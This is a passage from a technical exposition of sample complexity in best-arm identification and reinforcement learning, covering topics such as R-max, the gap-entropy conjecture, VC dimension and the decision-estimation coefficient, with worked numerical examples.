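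Neither elimination method is always better than equal division. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) compares their error guarantees and finds equal division moderately better when all the inferior options trail the best one by the same amount, as with the nine treatments at 50 percent. The elimination methods do much better when there is one close rival and the rest are poor.

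In the fixed-confidence problem, no reliable method can beat T\*, and one method matches it on every set of success rates as δ shrinks. Qin (2022) asked in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* whether the fixed-budget problem has such a number, often called its *complexity*. Kaufmann and colleagues had already found one for two options whose rewards follow bell curves with known variances. Degenne proved in 2023 that none exists for two options with yes-or-no rewards.

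Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, gave the same negative answer for three or more options and most standard kinds of reward. The proof compares real methods with an imaginary planner who knows the success rates, fixes the best shares in advance, and picks the option with the highest average. For any method that eventually finds the best option, there are success rates on which its chance of error falls more slowly than the planner's, by a factor of at least about

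1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², with j running from 3 to K.

This value is 1.17 for three options and 1.80 for ten, so on some set of ten success rates the method eventually needs about 1.8 times as many trials as the planner to reach an equally small error. Goldberger starts from one set of success rates and builds several alternative sets from it, each with a different best option. Recognising each alternative takes trials on different options, and no single division of the budget does well in all of them.

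Fixing the budget nevertheless has a limited effect on how many trials an agent needs. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, showed that an agent that does not know how hard its problem is can need about ln K times as many trials as the fixed-confidence theory suggests. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, proved that a fixed budget never increases the number of trials needed by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof converts any good fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one by dividing the budget into equal stages. The first stage runs the method with a tiny δ, and later stages use larger values. The agent stops any run that uses up its stage's share of the budget and accepts the answer from the first run that finishes.

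Even without a single complexity to aim for, researchers can ask whether one method is at least as good as another on every problem and better on some. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (2023) that no method improves on equal division in this way for two yes-or-no options. Goldberger reports that in 2025 Imbens and colleagues found a method that does for three or more options with bell-curve rewards of equal variance. Researchers don't yet know which methods can't be improved on in this way. The methods known to have the best worst-case rate take too much computation to use.

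### The cost of not knowing the sizes of the gaps

Track-and-Stop's guarantee concerns a fixed set of options and a vanishing δ. At a fixed confidence level, an agent also pays for finding out how large the gaps are, and with many options of different quality this cost can be substantial. Chen and Li conjectured a formula for it in 2016. They sort the inferior options into bands, so that gaps within a band differ by less than a factor of two. If H is the sum of 1/Δ_a² over all inferior options and p_r is the fraction of H that comes from band r, the *gap entropy* is

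Ent = Σ p_r ln(1/p_r).

According to the *gap-entropy conjecture*, the smallest expected number of trials for a given set of options is of order H·(ln(1/δ) + Ent). The expectation is an average over all ways of labelling the options, so no method can benefit from a lucky guess about which label is best.

*Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) gives a family of examples with high entropy. One member has 64 options with a gap of 1/2, 16 with a gap of 1/4, four with a gap of 1/8 and one with a gap of 1/16. Each of the four bands contributes 256 to H, so the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.4. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the entropy raises the expression by almost half. The ten treatments have only one band, so their entropy is zero.

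Chen and Li arrived at the formula by thinking about elimination. If a method deals with one band per round and gives that round an allowance δ_r out of its total δ, the round takes about H·p_r·ln(1/δ_r) trials. The total is smallest when δ_r = δ·p_r, which makes it about H·(ln(1/δ) + Ent). This calculation leaves open whether other kinds of method could do better, and an agent cannot use the division directly because it does not know the p_r. Chen, Li and Qiao proved part of the conjecture in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016). Their lower bound applies only when the gaps are powers of 1/2 and the method never needs more trials after an inferior option is removed.

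Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, and Yao and colleagues each proved the full conjecture for bell-curve rewards in September 2026. Yao and colleagues also had the proof assistant Lean check their main theorems. Both lower bounds use the fact that rejecting an option with a gap near 2⁻ʳ takes about 4ʳ trials on that option. For bands that are far apart, these trial counts fall into non-overlapping ranges. Aronow and colleagues compare all the bands in one reference world, where two options tie for best. If a method used too few trials on many bands, it would have a fair chance in that world of stopping in each of many non-overlapping ranges. Those chances would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

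Each team also gives one method that achieves the conjectured order without knowing the gaps, apart from a double-logarithmic term for separating the best two options. The theorems hold up to constant factors. Yao and colleagues' lower bound has a constant of 1/5 and their upper bounds have large constants, so the formula establishes how the amount of feedback needed grows but is no use for planning a trial.

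### Settling for an option that is good enough

Many of these trials go into distinguishing options that are almost equally good. Suppose one treatment cures 61 percent of patients and nine others each cure 60 percent. With gaps of 0.01, T\* is 80,000, and identifying the best treatment with 95 percent confidence takes at least 212,000 patients. If doctors only want a treatment that cures more than half of patients, they can use any of the ten.

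Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, study this aim. The agent has to name one option whose average exceeds a known threshold θ, or report that there is none. Let D_a be the distance of option a from the threshold and σ² the variance of its rewards. As δ becomes small, the expected number of trials is at least ln(1/δ) times

- 2σ²/D² if some option is good enough, where D is the distance of the best option from the threshold;
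- Σ 2σ²/D_a², summed over all options, if none is.

For the ten treatments and a threshold of 50 percent, D is 0.11 and the first expression is about 41. That suggests about 120 patients for δ = 0.05, compared with 212,000 for finding the best treatment. If all ten treatments cured 39 percent of patients, the doctors would have to rule out every one, which would take about 1,240 patients.

Jourdan and Réda's method reflects this difference. While every average is below the threshold, it tries the option with the least evidence against it. Once an average rises above the threshold, it tries the option with the most evidence in its favour.

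The formula for small δ includes the cost of confirming that an option is good but leaves out the search for one, which can dominate when good options are rare. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, account for both. Rank the options from best to worst and suppose that m of them exceed the threshold. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of trials is

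min over j from 1 to m of [ln(1/δ)/D_j² + H(j)], with H(j) = (1/j)·Σ 1/max(Δ_{j,a}², D_a²),

where the sum runs over all options and Δ_{j,a} is the difference between options j and a. The number j says how far down the ranking the agent is prepared to go. A lower-ranked option is closer to the threshold and takes longer to confirm, but the agent finds one sooner because j options will do, and H(j) therefore contains the factor 1/j.

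Suppose an agent has 100 options and a threshold of 50 percent, with one option at 90 percent, 49 at 70 percent and 50 at 30 percent. Confirmation contributes 19 and the search 1,370 for j = 1, compared with 75 and 31 for j = 50. The search term is so much larger for j = 1 because the agent spends most of its trials distinguishing the 90 percent option from the 49 others that are also above the threshold.

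## A corridor that pays only at its end

In the clinic, the doctors see the result of each treatment they choose. Other agents have to make many choices before they can get a reward. Suppose a corridor has 20 positions with two doors at each. The correct door leads to the next position, and the wrong one ends the attempt and returns the agent to the entrance. The correct door is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, with no pattern. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going through the last correct door and no reward before that.

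The corridor is a simple *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (the 20 positions) and a set of actions (the two doors). Each state s and action a have an average reward r(s, a) and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the agent will be in state s′ next. "Markov" means that these depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A strategy assigns one door to each position, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strategies, and only one of them reaches the reward.

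An agent that knew P and r would need no trials. It could calculate the best strategy backwards from the last step, using

V_h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′)],

where V_h(s) is the most reward it can expect from step h onwards if it is in state s. At position 20 the correct door is worth 1, so being at position 20 is worth 1, so the correct door at position 19 is worth 1, and so on back to the entrance. The agent needs feedback only because it does not know P and r.

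### Random and directed exploration

An agent that picks doors at random reaches the end of the corridor once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Favouring doors that have led to a reward does not help, because none has yet. As *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) explains, an agent that does not direct its exploration acts at random until it finds its first reward.

An agent that remembers its errors needs at most 21 attempts to reach the reward. When a door ends the attempt, the agent takes the other door next time, and when a door leads on, it uses that door again. It can therefore fail only once at each of the 20 positions. At ten attempts a day, it reaches the reward within about two days, while the random agent would take 287 years on average.

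This difference depends on both memory and knowing where each attempt ended. In the original corridor, where an attempt ends shows which door was wrong, and this rules out at least half of the remaining strategies. An agent that remembered its attempts but learned only whether each one succeeded could rule out just one strategy per failure, and would need about 524,000 attempts on average.

The agent also has to plan. Once it has found the first 12 correct doors, it must go through all of them again to test a door at position 13, and those 12 steps bring neither reward nor new information. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) calls exploration directed over several steps *deep exploration*, or "planning to learn". An agent that looked for untried doors only one step ahead would choose at random wherever it had tried both, so it would reach position 13 about once in 4,096 attempts.

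Experiments with neural networks show the same pattern. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, tested such corridors of up to 100 steps. An agent that usually took the best-looking action and occasionally a random one learned slowly in a short corridor and not at all in the longer ones. Agents that also estimated how much the total reward might vary, and favoured actions that might turn out well, consistently solved the 100-step corridor. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a related test called "deep sea", in which an agent must reach a chest in a grid of N rows and N columns. Acting randomly, it needs 2ᴺ attempts on average, which is more than a quadrillion when N = 50. When *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several learning methods on deep sea, only one, which was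 built for deep exploration, coped well with large grids.

### E3 and R-max

Early results about learning in general Markov decision processes showed only that an agent would eventually find the best strategy. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), a method that needs a number of actions polynomial in the number of states and the other quantities that describe the problem.

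An E3 agent divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, it takes whichever action it has tried least often there. The state becomes known once the agent has tried every action often enough to estimate the results closely. In a known state, the agent plans with a model that describes the known states accurately and combines all the others into a single state. It first computes the strategy that collects the most reward within the known states. It then computes the strategy most likely to reach an unknown state soon, by assigning reward only to the combined state. The agent follows the first strategy if it is nearly as good as the best possible one, and the second if not.

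Kearns and Singh proved that one of the two calculations always works. If the best strategy earns clearly more than the agent can earn within the known states, that strategy must have a fair chance of leaving them. The second calculation then finds a strategy that leaves them at least as often. Each time the agent leaves, it gains experience of an unknown state, and after a limited number of visits no unknown states remain.

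*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two calculations with one. An R-max agent assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward, R_max, at every step. It then follows the strategy that would be best if this were true. In the corridor, where nothing is random, one try per door is enough. The agent may open some doors needlessly, but each wrong door uses up at most one attempt, so it still fails no more than 20 times. Other researchers had already used this kind of optimism, mostly as a rule of thumb, and Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that it works.

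The central step of the proof compares the imagined world with the real one. The imagined world is at least as rewarding, so the agent's strategy earns at least as much there as the best strategy earns in reality. The two worlds differ only in actions the agent has rarely tried. If the agent has probability p of taking such an action within its planning period, its actual average reward is at most p·R_max lower than the average it imagined. So for any tolerance α, either the agent's average reward is within α of the best, or p is at least α/R_max and the agent has a fair chance of learning something. The agent does not know in advance which will happen.

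A polynomial number of steps can still be enormous. In the original version of R-max, the agent must try an action in a state at least (4NT·R_max/ε)³ times before it treats the result as known, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps it plans ahead, and ε is the tolerance in the average reward per step. With N = T = 20, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, that comes to about four trillion tries of each action in each state.

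### Counting the steps on which the agent does badly

An R-max agent never declares that it has finished learning, so nobody can count the trials up to that moment. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, counted the steps on which the agent is not near-optimal. This is the number of steps t for which

V^A(t) < V\*(s_t) − ε,

where V\*(s_t) is the most reward that any strategy could expect from the agent's present state, and V^A(t) is what the agent, as it then behaves, can expect from there.

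In the corridor, with ε = 0.1, every step of an attempt that will fail counts toward the total. The agent that remembers its errors fails at most once at each of the 20 positions, so its total is at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, however long it runs. For an agent that keeps acting at random, the total rises forever.

Kakade proved that, with high probability, a version of R-max keeps this count below a fixed polynomial limit, including in worlds with random outcomes. The limit does not depend on how long the agent runs. However, *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) notes that it restricts only the number of bad steps, not when they happen or how bad they are. An agent that first meets an unfamiliar state after five years in use may make its mistakes then. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (Ji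 and Li, 2023) adds that even the best possible limit on this count implies only a weak limit on regret, because a step that loses slightly more than ε counts the same as one that loses everything. Kakade's standard also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current state, so an agent that has blundered into a poor state can count as near-optimal if it makes the best of it.

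### The settled bound

Much of the later work assumes that the agent starts afresh after every H steps. Each such run is an *episode*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can find a strategy within ε of the best after a number of episodes that is, up to logarithmic factors,

SAH³/ε².

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and H, and ε is the accepted shortfall in that total. The probabilities may change from one step to the next. In the worst case, no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the baseline for all such problems.

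The formula resembles the earlier one for picking the best of many options, where K options with rewards between 0 and 1 take on the order of K/ε² trials. An agent in a Markov decision process has SAH combinations of state, action and step. The reward at stake can be as large as H, so a shortfall of ε is a fraction ε/H of the range. Replacing K with SAH and ε with ε/H gives SAH³/ε².

Like R-max, Zhang and colleagues' method is optimistic, but its optimism fades gradually. For each combination, the agent adds up the average reward it has seen, the estimated value of what comes next, and a bonus that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n tries. It then takes the action with the highest total. The regret over K episodes is at most about √(SAH³K), so the average shortfall per episode is at most about √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε when K = SAH³/ε².

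Take a problem with the corridor's dimensions, S = 20, A = 2 and H = 20, and let ε = 2, a tenth of the largest possible total. The formula gives

20 × 2 × 8,000 / 4 = 80,000 episodes,

nearly 4,000 times as many as the 21 attempts that are enough in the corridor. At ten a day, they would take about 22 years.

Most of the difference comes from chance. The bound has to cover worlds in which the same door can lead to different places on different occasions, so the agent must estimate the odds from many tries. When nothing is random, Zhang and colleagues' bound on regret falls to about SAH², or 16,000. An episode can lose at most 20, so that equals 800 wasted episodes, one for each combination of state, action and step. The corridor has only 40 of these combinations, because the agent meets each position at only one step. Half of them are correct doors, and the other half account for the 20 failures.

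Like many of the earlier bounds, this one describes how the requirement grows but is little use for planning, because the constant of 4,000 and the several logarithms in its proof multiply to more than five billion for a problem of this size.

### Burn-in

Several earlier methods already had regret of order √(SAH³K), but only after a long *burn-in*, the amount of experience an algorithm needs before its guarantee of efficient learning begins to hold. One of them, UCBVI, has a regret bound of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³. The second term does not grow with the number of episodes, so it eventually stops mattering. In the example it is 6.4 million, and the first term takes S³AH³, or 128 million, episodes to catch up with it. Zhang and colleagues compare the burn-in of several methods, with logarithms left out:

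| Method | Burn-in in episodes | With S = H = 20 and A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 128 million |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | about 10⁴⁴ |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 320,000 |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 128 million |
| Modified MVP (2023) | none | none |

An agent may learn well before its burn-in ends, but its guarantee is weaker until then. For ε = 2, UCBVI's guarantee requires about 3.3 million episodes instead of 80,000.

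Burn-in was long partly because earlier proofs for methods of this type needed enough data to estimate the whole environment accurately. A full table of transition probabilities has S²AH entries, or 16,000 in the example, while the agent has only 800 combinations to choose among. Kakade had noticed a similar gap in 2003. His upper bound grew with S² and his lower bound only with S, which suggested that an agent could act well without an accurate model of its environment. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for learning in episodes. Their agent updates its estimates only when the number of times it has tried some combination reaches a power of two. It therefore uses few different models while learning, which makes their errors easier to bound together.

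### Exploring before the goal is known

A delivery robot might explore a building before anyone has told it what to fetch. In *reward-free exploration*, the agent first learns how the environment responds and only then receives its reward function. It must be able to calculate a near-optimal strategy for any reward function without further trials.

The best known methods need about S²AH³/ε² episodes, and *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a matching lower bound up to logarithms. This is S times as many episodes as an agent needs for one known goal, so the example takes 1.6 million episodes instead of 80,000. With one known goal, errors in the estimated odds matter only if they affect that goal, and many of them cancel out. A goal set after the odds are estimated may be the one for which the errors add up the most. The original corridor is an exception,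 because an agent can learn where every door leads in 21 attempts by trying each door once.

Chen and Zhang study the case between these two, where the agent knows in advance that it must be able to pursue any of M goals. They prove that about SAH³·ln M/ε² episodes are enough, with no burn-in. In the example, ten goals would take about 184,000 episodes, compared with 800,000 if the agent learned each separately. All the goals share one model of the environment, so an episode on one goal also helps with the others. The agent makes an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well it would do on each goal, and practises more often on goals where the two are far apart. The advantage over reward-free exploration disappears once ln M reaches S, which for 20 states means about 485 million goals.

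### Other results since 2024

The bound of Zhang and colleagues still had logarithmic factors. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gave the first method whose expected regret matches the lower bound √(SAH³K) without any logarithmic factor. Standard methods use bonuses large enough to make it very unlikely that any estimate is ever too low, which multiplies their regret by a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. Zamir and colleagues let the bonus shrink faster as the agent gains experience. Some estimates then fall below the true values, but the proof limits the resulting harm. The result holds only when K is large enough, so it brings back a burn-in.

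*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) gives a regret bound whose main term, about √(SAK), does not depend on the episode length H, provided the odds are the same at every step and the total reward stays on a fixed scale. Over enough episodes, then, long chains of decisions need not make learning slower. But the bound also has a second term, of order S⁸A³. With 20 states and two actions, the main term becomes as large as the second only after S¹⁵A⁵, or about 10²¹, episodes. Nobody yet knows whether the second term can be made smaller.

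### Fresh starts, few states and recoverable errors

A deployed agent may not get a fresh start after each attempt. For example, a program that manages a company's stock has to work with whatever its earlier orders have left in the warehouse. E3 and R-max do not need resets, but burn-in is harder to avoid without them. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives a lower bound on regret for an agent on one unbroken run. The bound depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A and the *diameter* D, which is the average number of steps the quickest strategy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. For every method there is an environment in which the regret after T steps is at least T/4, for any T up to DSA/32. With 1,000 states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, the agent can lose a quarter of the maximum reward over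 its first 31,250 steps, even if it is given the diameter.

All these bounds also assume that the agent can tell which state it is in, and that there are few enough states for it to learn about each one separately. Ji and Li point out that even tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board has up to 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) states, so in larger problems the agent has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't.

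Finally, the agent must be able to recover from its errors. Brafman and Tennenholtz explain that an agent can learn what to do in a state only if it can return there often enough to compare its actions, and they consider their results interesting mainly for environments where every state stays reachable. Kearns and Singh observe that even then, an agent can make up for its "youthful mistakes" only if early and late rewards count equally, because a long run of good results then outweighs a bad start. If a wrong door in the corridor shut the agent out for good, an agent with no advance information would have about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the reward, whatever method it used.

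## Choosing a decision rule from a very large set

Suppose a clinic's doctors note ten yes/no facts about each patient, such as fever or a recent operation, and then decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic. A few days later, a laboratory test shows whether the patient needed one. Ten facts distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of patient, and a strategy here is a decision rule that assigns yes or no to each kind. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. The doctors could never try each rule on even one patient, but once a patient's test result arrives, they can check whether any given rule would have made the right decision for that patient.

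### One case tests every rule

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard calculation for a finite set Π of rules. The agent collects n labelled cases, which are cases with a known right answer, and picks the rule with the fewest errors on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate of any one rule differs from its true rate by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one of the |Π| rules is at most 2|Π|·exp(−nε²/2). This equals δ when

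n = 2 ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε².

If every measured rate is within ε/2 of the true rate, the chosen rule may be up to ε/2 worse than measured, and the best rule up to ε/2 better. The chosen rule is therefore within ε of the best.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the doctors need about 143,000 labelled cases to choose from the full set of 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. If they consider only rules that use at most one fact, they need about 1,360. There are 22 such rules: always prescribe, never prescribe, and two for each fact, such as "prescribe if there is fever" and "prescribe if there is no fever". At 20 patients a day, collecting the cases takes about ten weeks for the small set and more than 19 years for the full set.

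The bound guarantees only that the agent's rule will be nearly as good as the best rule in the set, which may itself be bad. Suppose patients need the antibiotic only when exactly one of two particular facts is true of them, and each fact is independently true of half the patients. Every one-fact rule is then wrong half the time, including the one the doctors choose after ten weeks.

If some rule in the set is never wrong, the agent needs fewer cases. The probability that a rule with an error rate above ε makes no mistakes in n cases is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in the calculation for rare failures. About ln(|Π|/δ)/ε cases are then enough, which is 61 for the small set and 7,100 for the full one.

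### Counting patterns instead of rules

The formula fails for infinite sets. "Prescribe if the temperature is above t" is a different rule for every t, so |Π| is infinite. But on n patients with different temperatures, these rules can produce only n + 1 patterns of answers, depending on where t falls among their temperatures. Two rules that give the same answers on those patients make the same errors on them, so the agent can count patterns instead of rules.

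The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. It is 1 for the temperature rules, because they can give either answer for a single patient, but no rule gives yes for the cooler of two patients and no for the warmer. It is 4 for the 22 one-fact rules and 1,024 for the full set.

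A set with VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d patterns on n cases, where e is about 2.72 and n is at least d. This bound grows only as a power of n, while the number of conceivable patterns is 2ⁿ. The number of cases needed is therefore at most of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and in the worst case no method can improve on that order. The number of adjustable settings in a rule is an unreliable guide to d. The rules "say yes if sin(ωx) is positive" have one setting, ω, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can fit any pattern on suitably placed points.

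### No free lunch, and the use of a prior

If the doctors rule out no decision rule in advance, results for one kind of patient provide no information about another kind. Suppose all 1,024 kinds are equally common and the doctors have seen 512 patients. They have not seen at least half of the kinds. For each unseen kind, the right answer is yes under half of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible truths and no under the other half, whatever the doctors have seen so far. Averaged over all these truths, any method is wrong about at least a quarter of future patients. This is a simple version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. With 40 facts there would be more than a trillion kinds, and the doctors would almost never see the same kind twice. The number of one-fact rules would increase only from 22 to 82, and the number of cases needed to choose among them from 1,360 to 1,620.

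So an agent can generalise only if it favours some rules in advance. It can do this without excluding the others. The union bound above divides the allowed error δ equally among the rules, but the agent can give each rule π its own share w(π), as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. It then adds a safety margin to each rule's measured error rate, larger for rules with smaller shares, and picks the lowest total. To come within ε of a particular rule π, it needs

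n = 2 ln(2/(w(π)δ))/ε²

cases. Equal shares of 1/|Π| give the earlier formula.

A *simplicity prior* gives larger shares to simpler rules. For example, a rule that takes L bits to describe can have a share of 2^(−L), provided no description is the beginning of another. With ε = 0.1, each extra bit of description adds 139 to the number of cases needed. The doctors could also give half of the total to the 22 one-fact rules and spread the other half over all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, without knowing beforehand whether the best rule is simple or complicated. If a one-fact rule is best, they need about 1,495 cases instead of 1,360. If the best rule is complicated, they need about 142,800, only 139 more than before.

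However, no prior can favour most rules. The shares add up to at most 1, so at most one rule in 1,024 can have a share of 2⁻¹⁰¹⁴ or more. For all the others, the prior reduces the 143,000 cases needed by less than 1 percent. An agent with a simplicity prior learns quickly if the truth is simple, but otherwise it may use a simple and mediocre rule for years before it has enough cases to justify a complicated one. Whether a prior helps depends on how well it matches the world. A prior may come from experts, from earlier tasks or, for a language model, from pre-training.

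### Seeing only the result of the chosen action

In this example, the laboratory test gives the right answer whatever the doctors prescribe. If the doctors saw only whether the patient recovered on the treatment they chose, each case would test only the rules that would have chosen the same treatment. With A treatments assigned at random, any given rule would be tested in about one case in A, so the doctors would need about A times as many cases.

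Foster and Rakhlin show that a factor of this size is generally unavoidable. Let F be a finite set of models that predict the average result of each of A treatments for each kind of patient, and suppose one of them is right. Over T patients, the best regret guarantee that depends only on A, T and ln|F| is of order √(A·T·ln|F|). The average regret per patient then falls to ε after about A·ln|F|/ε² patients. The number of kinds of patient does not appear in this formula.

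One method that achieves this rate, *SquareCB*, fits a model to all past results to predict the result of each treatment. It then picks a treatment at random, giving each one a lower probability the further its predicted result falls below the best prediction. Any standard prediction technique can supply the model. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies that have deployed SquareCB or its way of choosing treatments.

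### Predicting takes log N errors and acting takes N tries

A factor of A matters little with two treatments, but it can make learning impractical when there are as many actions as hypotheses. Suppose exactly one of N = 1,048,576 passwords opens a system.

We first consider a program that only predicts. It has N hypotheses, each of which answers yes or no in every round, and one of them is always right. The program gives the same answer as the majority of the hypotheses that have not yet made an error. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were wrong too, and it discards the ones that were. It can therefore make at most log₂ N = 20 errors, however long it runs.

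A similar limit holds for probability forecasts, even if no hypothesis is perfect. The program starts with equal weights, predicts the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It always gives the observed outcomes at least 1/N of the probability that the best hypothesis gave them. Its total loss, measured as the sum of −ln(probability of what happened), therefore exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most ln N, or 13.9. With unequal weights, the limit for a hypothesis with starting weight w is ln(1/w), so a simplicity prior works here as well.

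The agent that has to find the password does much worse. It needs about 524,000 tries on average, like the corridor agent that learned only whether each attempt succeeded. A program predicting the results of those tries could answer "wrong password" every time and be wrong only on the last try. The agent learns little from each failure because nearly every hypothesis predicted it. Foster and Rakhlin use essentially this example to show that no method can guarantee regret of order √(T·ln|F|) when the agent has to generalise across actions and not only across patients.

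*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) points out that accurate beliefs about what the agent has seen are not enough either, if the agent maximises expected reward under a prior. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, option B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and each round's reward counts 10 percent less than the one before. If B is good, trying it gains the agent an extra 0.5 in every round from then on, which is worth 5 in total after discounting. If B is bad, trying it once loses 0.5. Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if its prior probability of being good exceeds 1/11. An agent that starts at 5 percent never tries B, so it never gets evidence that could change its estimate. If B is good, the agent misses half of the available reward in every round.

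The same can happen under a simplicity prior that covers everything a computer could simulate. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined, gives each possible program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length. Sunehag and Hutter report later proofs that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment, and that no agent can if it discounts the future at a constant rate.

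### Learning among N arbitrary environments

An agent can guarantee that it will eventually behave well if it has a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. States in these environments need not repeat, and what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far.

If nothing is random, Sunehag and Hutter's agent is simple. Among the environments that agree with everything it has seen, it picks the one that promises the most reward, and follows the best strategy for that environment until an observation contradicts it. As long as no contradiction comes, the agent receives the reward it was promised, which is at least as much as the true environment could offer. Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and shrink in value by a factor γ per step, so that the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The number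 of steps on which the agent is more than ε below the best possible total is then at most

N·ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ).

With N = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible total, this comes to about 230,000 steps.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, solved the harder case with randomness. Their method, MERL, compares total rewards because a complete history never occurs twice, so the agent can't count what follows it as it could with a state in a Markov decision process. At each step, MERL finds the strategy and the pair of remaining environments for which the predicted totals differ most. If they differ by more than ε/4, the agent follows that strategy for a fixed number of steps and compares the reward it collects with both predictions, at least one of which must be noticeably wrong. Over many tests, the errors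 of a wrong environment add up and the agent discards it, while the errors of the true one average out to zero. If no two environments differ by that much, the agent can trust any of them, and it follows the best strategy for the first on its list.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which this agent is not within ε of the best is at most of order

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³),

apart from logarithmic factors. In the same example, this is ten million steps, and the constants and logarithms in the proof multiply it by more than a billion. Computing the tests can also take time exponential in the length of the agent's planning period.

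The factor N is unavoidable in general. Lattimore and colleagues describe N environments in which the agent chooses among N actions, and a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Trying one action gives almost no information about the other environments, as in a search for the best of many treatments, so every method needs as many steps as the formula gives, up to logarithmic factors.

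For other sets of environments, the bound is far too pessimistic. The corridor with 20 positions could be any of 1,048,576 environments, yet the agent that remembered its errors needed at most 21 attempts.

An infinite set of environments can still have a finite bound on bad steps if it is *compact*. The distance between two environments is the largest difference in expected total reward between them, over all strategies and histories. In a compact set, a finite number of environments is enough to come within ε of all the others. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the bound for N environments then holds with this number in place of N, for an agent that comes within 2ε of the best. Without compactness, there may be no finite bound. If the set contains every environment, then for any agent it contains one that makes that agent choose badly infinitely often. The set of all computable environments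 has no finite bound that covers every environment in it either, even if the agent puts a simplicity prior on the set.

### When actions reveal enough

What separates the corridor from the password is how much the agent learns when it acts badly. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, turned this into a general measure, the *decision-estimation coefficient*. In the version for repeated one-step decisions, the agent has an estimate f̂ of each action's average reward. It chooses a probability for each action, and an opponent who knows these probabilities then picks the true average rewards f from the set F. The coefficient is the value of

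min over p of max over f of E[f(a_f) − f(a) − γ·(f(a) − f̂(a))²],

for the least favourable estimate f̂. Here p stands for the agent's probabilities, a is the action drawn from them, and a_f is the best action if f is true. The number γ no longer discounts the future. It says how much regret the agent accepts for a unit of information. The first two terms are the regret, and the last rewards the agent for actions that show its estimate to be wrong. If the coefficient is small, then whatever the truth is, the agent either loses little or learns a lot.

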